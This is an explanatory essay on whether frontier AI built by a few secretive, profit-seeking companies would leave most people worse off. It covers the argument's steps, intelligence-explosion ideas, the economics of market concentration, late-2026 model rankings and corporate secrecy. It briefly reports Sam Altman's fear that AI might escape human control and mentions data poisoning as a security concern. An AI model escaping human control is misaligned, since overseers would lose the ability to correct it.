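# Would Advanced AI Built by a Few Profit-Driven Companies Leave Most of Humanity Worse Off?

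## The claim and what it compares

A small number of companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies seek profit, and they publish little about how they make their strongest models. Critics fear that this arrangement will leave most of humanity worse off, once AI has remade the economy, than people could have been had the technology arrived in some other way. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

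1. A few organisations lead the development of the strongest AI.
2. They hide their know-how: the unpublished methods, data recipes, experimental results and engineering skill that go into a leading model.
3. Their decisions therefore shape how fast transformative AI arrives and how well anyone outside can oversee it.
4. A lead in transformative AI brings wealth and power to whoever holds it.
5. Owners who seek profit will not share that wealth and power enough.
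6. Most people therefore end up worse off than they could have been.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest level of capability. Concentration is the share of frontier capability, or of the income and control it brings, held by a few organisations or people. Step 1 concerns concentration of capability, and step 4 concerns concentration of income and control. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument.

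The conclusion is weaker than some related warnings. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reserves "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Step 6 could be true in a far milder world, with elections intact and incomes rising.

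Someone can also accept some of the steps and reject others. A company that published all its methods but owned most of the world's AI chips would still collect much of the income, so rejecting step 2 doesn't remove the worry about money. Secrecy matters more for oversight. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that the more AI development happens in secret, the harder most people will find it to oppose moves that concentrate power further.

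### Singularity and intelligence explosion

Much of the argument's urgency comes from an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He famously claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) quotes the claim with this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

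Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its modern sense. He used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought this intelligence might come through AI, computer networks, links between brains and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

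An intelligence explosion is the feedback in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems, faster and faster. A singularity is the period people would live through if that feedback were strong enough to make technical change too fast for them to predict or follow. Good's forecasts were too early. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. A weaker form of the feedback now exists. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, observes that each generation of AI coding agents helps build the next, but adds that "we're not fully there yet".

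Neither Good nor Vinge assumed that the gains would spread by themselves. Good expected efficient robots to cause unemployment, and hoped that the machines would suggest political and economic remedies for the problems they created. Vinge wrote that truly productive work was already becoming limited to an ever smaller elite.

Someone can accept all six steps without believing in a singularity. AI that did most paid work would still move income from workers to owners, even if it improved at a pace people could follow. An intelligence explosion matters mainly at step 4, because it could turn a lead of months into a permanent one. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the explosion could also stall and let rivals catch up.

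### Worse than what, and by what measure

Whether most people would be "worse off than they could have been" depends heavily on which alternative we compare the actual outcome with, and there are at least four candidates.

- **Many developers.** The technology is roughly the same and arrives at roughly the same time, but more organisations own it.
- **Public development.** Governments or an international body build it. The profit motive goes, while the number of developers may stay small or shrink to one.
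- **Slower development.** The same companies may lead, but legislatures, courts and workers have more time to adjust. People also wait longer for the benefits. Good expected medicine to "make giant strides every month" once the explosion began, and a delay has a cost for anyone who is ill in the meantime.
- **No such AI.** Life goes on much as it is. That is a low bar for many people: 80,000 Hours counts over 800 million who live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections.

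Comparing advanced AI with an alternative is useful only if the alternative was possible. Vinge doubted that a world without advanced AI was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". If he was right, the fact that most people would have preferred no such AI is weak evidence about whether companies should be the ones to build it. His argument is weaker if the alternative is slower development, since rivals who cannot agree to stop might still agree to delay, and he offers no evidence about such agreements.

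Whether most people are worse off depends as much on the measure as on the comparison. The first measure is income, and the table gives invented yearly incomes, in thousands of dollars, for a society of five people. In the last column, person E owns the only AI company.

| | Today | AI with many owners | AI with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Person B | 15 | 30 | 25 |
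| Person C | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Person D | 25 | 50 | 40 |
| Person E | 30 | 60 | 390 |
| **Average** | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| **Median** | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The average income is two and a half times as high with one owner as with many, because E's income pulls it up. The median, the income of the person in the middle, falls from 40 to 30. All five people are richer than they are today, so a defender of the single company can truthfully say that AI has made everybody better off. But four of the five are poorer than they would be with many owners, which is what "worse" means in step 6.

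E could give the other four 30 in all, enough to bring them up to what they would have had with many owners, and still keep 360. So when concentration comes with a much larger total, whether most people end up worse off depends almost entirely on step 5, which is whether the owner chooses to pay or a government requires it. But the larger total is an assumption. A company without competitors can charge more and sell less, so there may be less to share as well as fewer people holding it.

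"Most people" also has to mean most people in the world, and the money from a national tax does not reach them. Goertzel expects rich countries to respond to job losses with something like a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but asks who will pay for it in the Central African Republic.

Income doesn't measure political voice. 80,000 Hours grants that AI might make most people richer than the very richest are now, if those in power chose to allow it, while almost nobody had a say in anything important. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) finds the same gap between income and voice in a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wrote, while saying he was quite uncertain, that one future economy might have AI systems distribute resources to humans based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward. The essay likens such an AI to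 a benevolent dictator. Median income could be very high in that future, but it would make up for lost political voice only while the payments continued, and people without a say would have no way to insist that they did.

Voice also includes more than the vote, since people could keep the right to vote and still lose most of their other power. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the results one wants, even when others resist. They divide the loss of power into political, economic, military and epistemic forms, the last being a loss of control over what one knows and believes.

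A world with many owners and a high median income is no improvement if it carries a much greater chance that everyone dies, and people disagree about which course is safer. Irving John Good thought the danger lay in delay, writing that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Anthropic, by Goertzel's account, wants the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing, because small faults might compound as AI systems build their successors. There is no agreed way to weigh a point of extinction risk against a fall in the median income, so two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about step 6.

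### Three separate complaints

Critics of the AI companies tend to combine three complaints: there are too few developers, they seek profit, and they hide what they know. Any of these can be true without the others.

In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that sooner or later there should be only one of his "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. This would concentrate control completely, but in an organization without shareholders. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two oracles, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

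Profit-driven companies can still be fairly open. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported in August that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would soon do the same for a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its training data and methods may stay secret. Such a release therefore spreads the use of a model much further than it spreads the knowledge needed to build the next one.

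Secrecy is not unique to commercial AI development. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which the United States government, afraid of falling behind China, merges all American AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. This move establishes public control, but it also increases secrecy and reduces the number of independent developers. By the end, the executives effectively run the council because its members rely on AI systems built by the companies to understand the world.

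Because the complaints differ, a remedy for one can leave another unaddressed or make it worse. Breaking up the largest company would add developers and might intensify the race between them. Nationalising it would remove the shareholders, but the company would quite possibly stop publishing the few papers it still does. A law that forced companies to publish their methods would end much of the secrecy but wouldn't change who owns the data centres.

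### Who has made the claim

The most direct version of the claim comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and competitor to these companies, whose SingularityNET project is building a decentralised AI system, one with no central owner. In *Dr Ben Goertzel*, an article for the London newspaper City AM, he wrote that a good outcome from the singularity depends partly on decentralised networks having more control over AI infrastructure than "mega-corporations" such as Google do. His main reason, which bears on step 5, is that AI that serves its developer's aims, whether profit or national interest, may not serve humanity. He openly acknowledges his stake in the matter and denies that decentralisation is good or safe in itself.

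OpenAI's founders held a related view in December 2015. They set the organisation up as a non-profit and said that not needing to make a financial return would help it benefit humanity as a whole. Their complaint was about profit, and OpenAI has since become a for-profit company. Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* made a similar criticism of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that his essay on a "gentle singularity" left out how the technology would be distributed and who would control it.

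*Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reported an interview of 23 August 2026 in which Altman worried that a handful of companies or people might come to control AI and leave everyone else without a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also feared that AI might escape human control, and thought that this fear could itself concentrate control in a few hands, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took the remark as a dig at Amodei, who has called for stronger government regulation. Altman returned to the theme in September (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*) and again in November, when TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quoted him on the danger that "one person or company or country gets way too powerful".

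Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had told Axios much the same two weeks before Altman's August interview, saying he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

In such statements, the heads of some of the companies in question admit less than they seem to. Altman and Zuckerberg both accept something like step 4, that a lead could bring too much power, but neither blames profit or proposes that his own company give up its lead. Zuckerberg proposes putting the technology "in everybody's hands", which is also Meta's plan for its products. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025.

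The researchers who study power concentration have no rival product to sell, and they worry about more than companies. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Its scenarios include heads of state and generals as well as chief executives, and it warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. These researchers support step 4 with some confidence but step 5 only in part, because they think an owner can hold on to power without seeking profit.

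The main opposing view is that fewer developers and more secrecy would be safer, because dangerous capabilities would reach fewer people and a developer without rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours takes this view seriously and says it does not know whether concentration would, on balance, increase or reduce the other risks from AI.

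## Why a few companies build the most advanced AI

Step 1 of the argument, that a few organisations lead the development of the strongest AI, is the easiest to check. In mid-November 2026 the five best-scoring models on a widely used index came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The later steps depend more on why there are so few leaders and whether the number will fall. A single leader, unlike three close rivals, wouldn't have to watch competitors' prices and release dates.

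### A large cost to train, a small cost to serve

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) say there are few firms mainly because of costs. A developer first pays for pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. This fixed cost is the same whether one customer uses the model or a billion do. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Adapting a model to a particular use, such as healthcare, costs much less, and running it for one more customer costs very little. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about a syllable long) from its GPT-4o model, a price probably close to its own cost.

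Training a model costs the same however many customers use it, which favours large companies. A company that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $1,000 from each of a million customers, but only $100 from each of ten million. One model can also write code, edit text and give health advice, so its developer can recover the cost of training from many industries.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled every year for fifteen years, and they note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Developers were willing to pay partly because "scaling laws" gave them some confidence about the result of a huge training run before they committed to it. These laws are patterns that let developers predict how much a model will improve with more computing.

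Running a model now costs more than the textbook account suggests, because the best models generate a great deal of text to reach an answer. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Anthropic's top model took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task in its tests. That is the price a customer pays, and Anthropic's own cost may be lower. Still, a developer now needs enormous data centres to serve its customers as well as to train its models. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

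### How many firms the market can hold

Economists use the Cournot model to predict how many firms a market with costs like these will have. Suppose customers buy a quantity Q of AI services at a price of a − bQ, so the price falls as the firms together sell more. Serving one more unit costs c, and training an AI model costs F. Each of n identical firms chooses how much to sell, q, and takes the sales of the others as given.

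Before it pays for training, a firm earns (a − bQ − c) × q. It does best at the point where selling slightly more would add nothing to its profit, which is where a − c − bQ − bq = 0. All the firms sell the same amount, so Q = nq, and therefore:

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

At that quantity each unit sells for (a − c)/(n + 1) more than it costs to serve. Multiplying this margin by q gives:

profit per firm = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

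Firms keep entering until this profit no longer covers F. The table uses 100 for (a − c)²/b, which represents the size of the market.

| Firms (n) | Profit per firm before training | Covers F = 4? | Covers F = 11? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 6.3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4.0 | Yes, exactly | No |
| 5 | 2.8 | No | No |

The market can support four firms when training costs 4, but only two when it costs 11. If the training cost, F, tripled from 4 to 12 in a year while the market stayed the same, the market could support only one.

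But the market may also grow. If it triples too, from 100 to 300, a fourth firm earns 300/25 = 12 and can still pay for its training. If it only doubles, to 200, a fourth firm would earn 8 and drop out, leaving three firms that earn 12.5 each. The number of firms depends on how fast training costs grow relative to the market, so rising costs alone don't mean fewer developers.

Having more firms can also reduce the total gain, even when customers benefit. When F is 4 and there are four firms, customers get services worth 32 more than they pay, and the firms have nothing left after training. With two firms, customers gain only 22, but the firms keep 14. The total rises from 32 to 36 because the firms pay for two training runs instead of four. So having fewer owners can increase the total while leaving everyone else a smaller share of it, as in the invented society of five people.

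Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. They put worldwide spending on generative AI at $3 billion in 2023. By August 2026, Anthropic's yearly revenue alone had passed $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That is more than twenty times the whole 2023 market, without counting OpenAI, Google or any other company. A training bill that tripled every year would have grown about thirtyfold in three years, so sales may well have kept pace with costs. However, these figures measure revenue, while the economic model depends on profit.

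The early history is also evidence against a simple slide towards monopoly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a significant lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. Beating a model from March 2023 is much easier than leading the field, but xAI's rise suggests that a newcomer with enough money could take the lead or come close.

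The Cournot model leaves out how fiercely these firms compete on price. Korinek and Vipra compare the market of 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving a customer. If the products were identical and this went on indefinitely, nobody could recover the cost of training, and at most one firm would last. Several have lasted because their models differ and because they are funded by investors who hope for later profits or by a parent company with another business. Low prices therefore show that the firms compete now, but they may also mean that some of them can't go on for long.

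### Chips, staff, data and cloud companies

Even a rich newcomer can struggle to buy the chips it needs. One bank estimated that Nvidia controlled 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Several stages of chipmaking also have near-monopoly suppliers. Epoch AI found that by mid-2026 the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Most companies cannot match that spending, and much of the advantage goes to companies that commit early. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that firms with enough money can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Better access to chips helps these firms build better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next data centre.

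Skilled researchers tend to join companies that already have the chips, because they want the computing power for frontier work and benefit from working beside others who do it. A newcomer often has to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move. Training new researchers takes years, and the universities that would train them are losing researchers to industry too. Korinek and Vipra cite figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

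Data gives a weaker advantage than chips. Google, Meta and xAI can train on material from their own platforms, while many other sites now block AI developers from collecting their pages. One study found that 79 percent of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI used for this. But developers can now generate much of their training data with existing models, which replaces scarce data with computing. Users' conversations with a chatbot also improve it less than one might expect. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans on diminishing returns to data. If the benefit of each new batch shrinks fast enough, a company that is behind can gain more from extra data than the leader does.

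Cloud companies have invested heavily in AI developers. By late 2024 Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud supplier. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic. The two young companies could hardly have challenged Google without this money, but it also left them dependent on firms that build, or might build, competing models. Microsoft was developing its own models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that the company could use its control over OpenAI's computing to "strangle" its partner.

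Large companies can also remove a possible competitor without a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in exchange for a licensing deal worth $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think all three deals reflected how many developers the market could support once training became so expensive.

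### The leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, office work, science and general knowledge into one score, its Intelligence Index. The table shows the top of the ranking in mid-November, based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published a day later. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is its predecessor's 57 plus its reported gain of five points.

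| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |

Six points separate first place from fifth. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which appeared on 28 October, scored nine points higher than its Gemini 4 Argon, which had appeared four weeks earlier, on 30 September. The leader's margin therefore equals roughly a month of a rival's progress, at least at that autumn's pace.

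The company in first place changes just as quickly. On 27 October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led the index. Google took the lead the next day, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and by 17 November Anthropic had regained it with Fable 5.2. Earlier, in August, Cloutier and colleagues had described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", which they thought open-weight models were starting to challenge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google was back among the top three less than six weeks later, with a model that scored 23 points higher than its previous large one.

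Other tests put other companies in front. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first there for 16 to 22 November with 1,527 points, while Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with 1,503. Under Arena's Elo system, a lead of D points gives a chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so this 24-point lead gives Gemini about a 53 percent chance. The votes reflect what people like and can miss differences that show up in long and difficult work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor results in software engineering. A different company leads each of these three rankings.

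The rivals also cut prices. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below the model it replaced. Google launched Argon and Carbon at half their standard price, and then set Neon's standard price a quarter below Carbon's. Customers who don't need the newest capability gain most. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. But the most capable models have become more expensive to use. A task on Fable 5.2 costs about twice what it cost on Fable 5.1 in October, so competition hasn't yet done much for customers who need the leading model.

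### How far behind the others are

Open-weight models are the most obvious check on the leading companies, since a customer who dislikes those companies' prices or terms can run one independently. Estimates of how far these models trail range from three to ten months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag of six to seven months in hacking and cyber defence.

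The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern in October, when it rebuilt its index to give most of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also tests more scientific research, where Kimi K3.1 Pro does badly, so the use of private tests can't explain the whole change. Moonshot also hadn't yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

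A lag of several months is still short enough to limit what the leaders can charge. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They argue that if such models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, the leaders could lose most of their margins. That would make monopoly profits unlikely, but it could also leave fewer companies able to pay for the next training run.

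Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and US export controls restrict their access to advanced chips. In the entry model, such controls raise costs for Chinese firms but not for American ones, so fewer Chinese firms can afford to compete at the frontier. China responded with state investment, including a $47.5 billion fund, and rapidly expanded its own chip production. But in 2024 Korinek and Vipra judged that China still trailed the global leaders in chipmaking.

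Chinese developers still compete near the front despite the chip controls, though for now they trail by months. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Across the whole index it was 12 points behind, and no Chinese model made the top 20 in IT之家's report of the Arena votes. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the chip controls, because Chinese developers may also differ from American ones in money, staff and data.

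### From oligopoly to monopoly

The leading AI companies of 2026 form a contested oligopoly, in which a few firms dominate but none is safe from the others. Korinek and Vipra fear that this competition will not last, because many digital platform markets began the same way. Newcomers rushed in, competed fiercely and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few companies earning monopoly profits.

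AI resembles platform markets in its economies of scale and in its users' tendency to stay with the product they know. But a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, while someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. This makes it easier for customers to leave an AI product than a social network, which weakens the comparison with platforms.

If training costs outgrew sales, or investors stopped covering losses, the developers without another source of income would probably drop out first. Google can draw on its parent company's other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside funding and customer revenue. Each departure would raise the remaining firms' profits and make it easier for them to finance their next models.

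A company could also win by restricting its rivals' supplies. A cloud provider that builds its own models might limit how much computing power a competitor can use, or charge it more. Takeovers among the leading companies, including deals like Microsoft's with Inflection AI, would have a similar effect if regulators allowed them. An intelligence explosion could put one developer too far ahead for the others to catch up.

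Counting developers can also make the market look more competitive than it is. Marciniak observes that several models may rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or route to customers. The November 2026 ranking, for example, has three companies at the top, including Google and Anthropic, but Google's parent company was already an investor in Anthropic by 2024.

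## Why companies keep their methods secret, and what stays hidden

A newcomer with enough money can buy chips and hire researchers, but no leading company will sell its experimental results. Step 2 of the argument is that frontier developers hide this kind of know-how, and they do hide a great deal of it. How much that matters depends on what stays hidden, from whom and for how long. A secret protects its owner far less if rivals learn it after four months than if they never do.

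### Costly to discover, cheap to copy

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) treats invention as the production of knowledge, which costs a lot to discover and almost nothing to pass on. Once it exists, society gains most if everyone who can use it gets it free. But a company that gives its discoveries away earns nothing from them, so companies left to compete will do too little research. Economists call a company's ability to capture the gains from its own discoveries "appropriability".

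A discovery is hard to sell because buyers can't judge what it is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Companies therefore mostly rely on patents, secrecy, or moving faster than anyone can copy them.

Patents protect AI training methods poorly. To get one, a company has to publish how its invention works. It then has to catch anyone who uses the invention without permission, which is hard when rivals train their models in their own data centres, where outsiders can't watch. Google holds a US patent on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which its researchers described in a 2017 paper, but OpenAI and the other leading developers still built their models on the same design.

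That leaves secrecy and speed, which work together. Suppose a company spends $50 million to find a better training method, which then earns it an extra $10 million a month until its rivals have the method too. It needs a five-month lead to break even. If it publishes the method and rivals catch up in three months, it earns $30 million, a loss of $20 million. If it keeps the method secret and they take eight months, it earns $80 million, a profit of $30 million.

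Secrecy costs everyone else money, because rivals pay to rediscover the same method. If three of them each spend another $50 million, the industry has paid $200 million for something it could have had for $50 million. But a rule that forced publication might leave the world without the method, because a company that expects to lose $20 million won't look for it. Arrow thought governments, or other bodies that don't depend on making a profit, should pay for more of the research.

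### From open promises to closed papers

OpenAI began as roughly that kind of body. In its founding announcement in December 2015, it said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world.

On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI was founded, Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the technology once it existed, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever was partly worried that openness could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He also noted that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the short term. OpenAI's public statement in April 2018 was milder. It wrote in its charter that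 safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing. It released the emails only in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but refused to release the full version, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It still published a paper describing the model's design and how it had gathered the training data. Two computer scientists from Brown University used the paper to train a replica with about $50,000 worth of computing, and released it that August. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

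With GPT-2, OpenAI had described most of its method and withheld the product, which is hard to explain as a way of making money. With GPT-4, it did the reverse. It sold access to the model from March 2023, but its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. The report cited competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. Selling the product while keeping the method secret is what a company with an appropriability problem would do.

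Google kept publishing for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. A six-month delay makes more sense as a way to protect a commercial lead than as a way to prevent misuse, because most dangerous methods are still dangerous six months later.

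### How much the companies disclose

The most thorough measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt to many uses. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the companies could then dispute the result.

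The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. The table shows the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
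| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average of the nine** | 55 | 49 | −6 |

The 17-point fall in the average score overstates the change, because the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points on average. Most of the rest came from changes in which companies the index included. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered for the first time and averaged about 22, while the five companies that left had scored above the 2024 average.

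Even the six points are hard to interpret, because the questions also changed. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of them harder. A company could once earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that fills in its own report can also score higher, because it can add facts that no outsider would find. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to do so, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped.

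Companies that have stopped disclosing information they used to share are better evidence of growing secrecy than the change in the average. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta published a detailed technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

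Companies disclose least about how they build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. Only IBM and Writer revealed what their models cost. IBM put the cost of one small model at about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. All 13 companies did publish the rules their customers have to follow.

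The index has limits that a better questionnaire wouldn't remove. Each question counts for one point, so publishing the terms of use is worth as much as publishing the computing used for the final training run. Companies earn points for what they disclose, but the scorers can't go into the companies to check that it is true. The index also covers only one released model from each company, chosen as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the scores don't reflect anything the companies were running privately. The figures are ageing too, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) still relied on the December 2025 edition.

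### The reasons companies give

Some companies gave the index reasons for their refusals, and these help to separate the commercial motive from the others. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It feared that attackers who knew its data sources could poison them by planting harmful material for the model to learn from. It also wrote that exact computing figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and might help bad actors reverse-engineer the model.

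Security is a good reason to hide some things. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of the whole training run, and a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it. But neither risk explains why a company would hide a model's total cost or how much water it used. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about their precautions against stolen weights to earn that point, even though this is where one would most expect companies to cite security as a reason for silence.

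Fear of lawsuits explains much of the secrecy about training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion, and other copyright holders could use a published list of sources as evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that similar fears discourage companies from publishing risk tests, because a customer who was harmed could use the results in court. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

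Wan and colleagues attribute most of the differences between companies to choice, since IBM's score of 95 shows that nothing prevents a company from being open. But IBM has less to lose from openness. A rival who copied its recipe for a $10 million model would still be far from the frontier, and its business customers want assurances about where the data came from. The researchers also note that developers disclose the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most. Arrow's account predicts this, because a company that has spent more on its know-how loses more by giving it away.

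Fear of regulation is much harder to document, because a company that kept quiet to avoid regulators would hardly say so on a questionnaire.

### Open weights with closed recipes

Releasing a model's weights does little to change this. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, averaged 81 in the index. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also release weights, and their models are much more widely used, but they averaged only 30.

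In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's questions about pre-training to 41 releases that anyone can download. For 27 of these, the developer had released the weights but little else, and the average score was 5.2 out of 24. The other 14, which came with training code and data or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.1. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since code and data also earn points. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 weights-only releases, but they didn't give its mix of subjects or release the training code for any of them.

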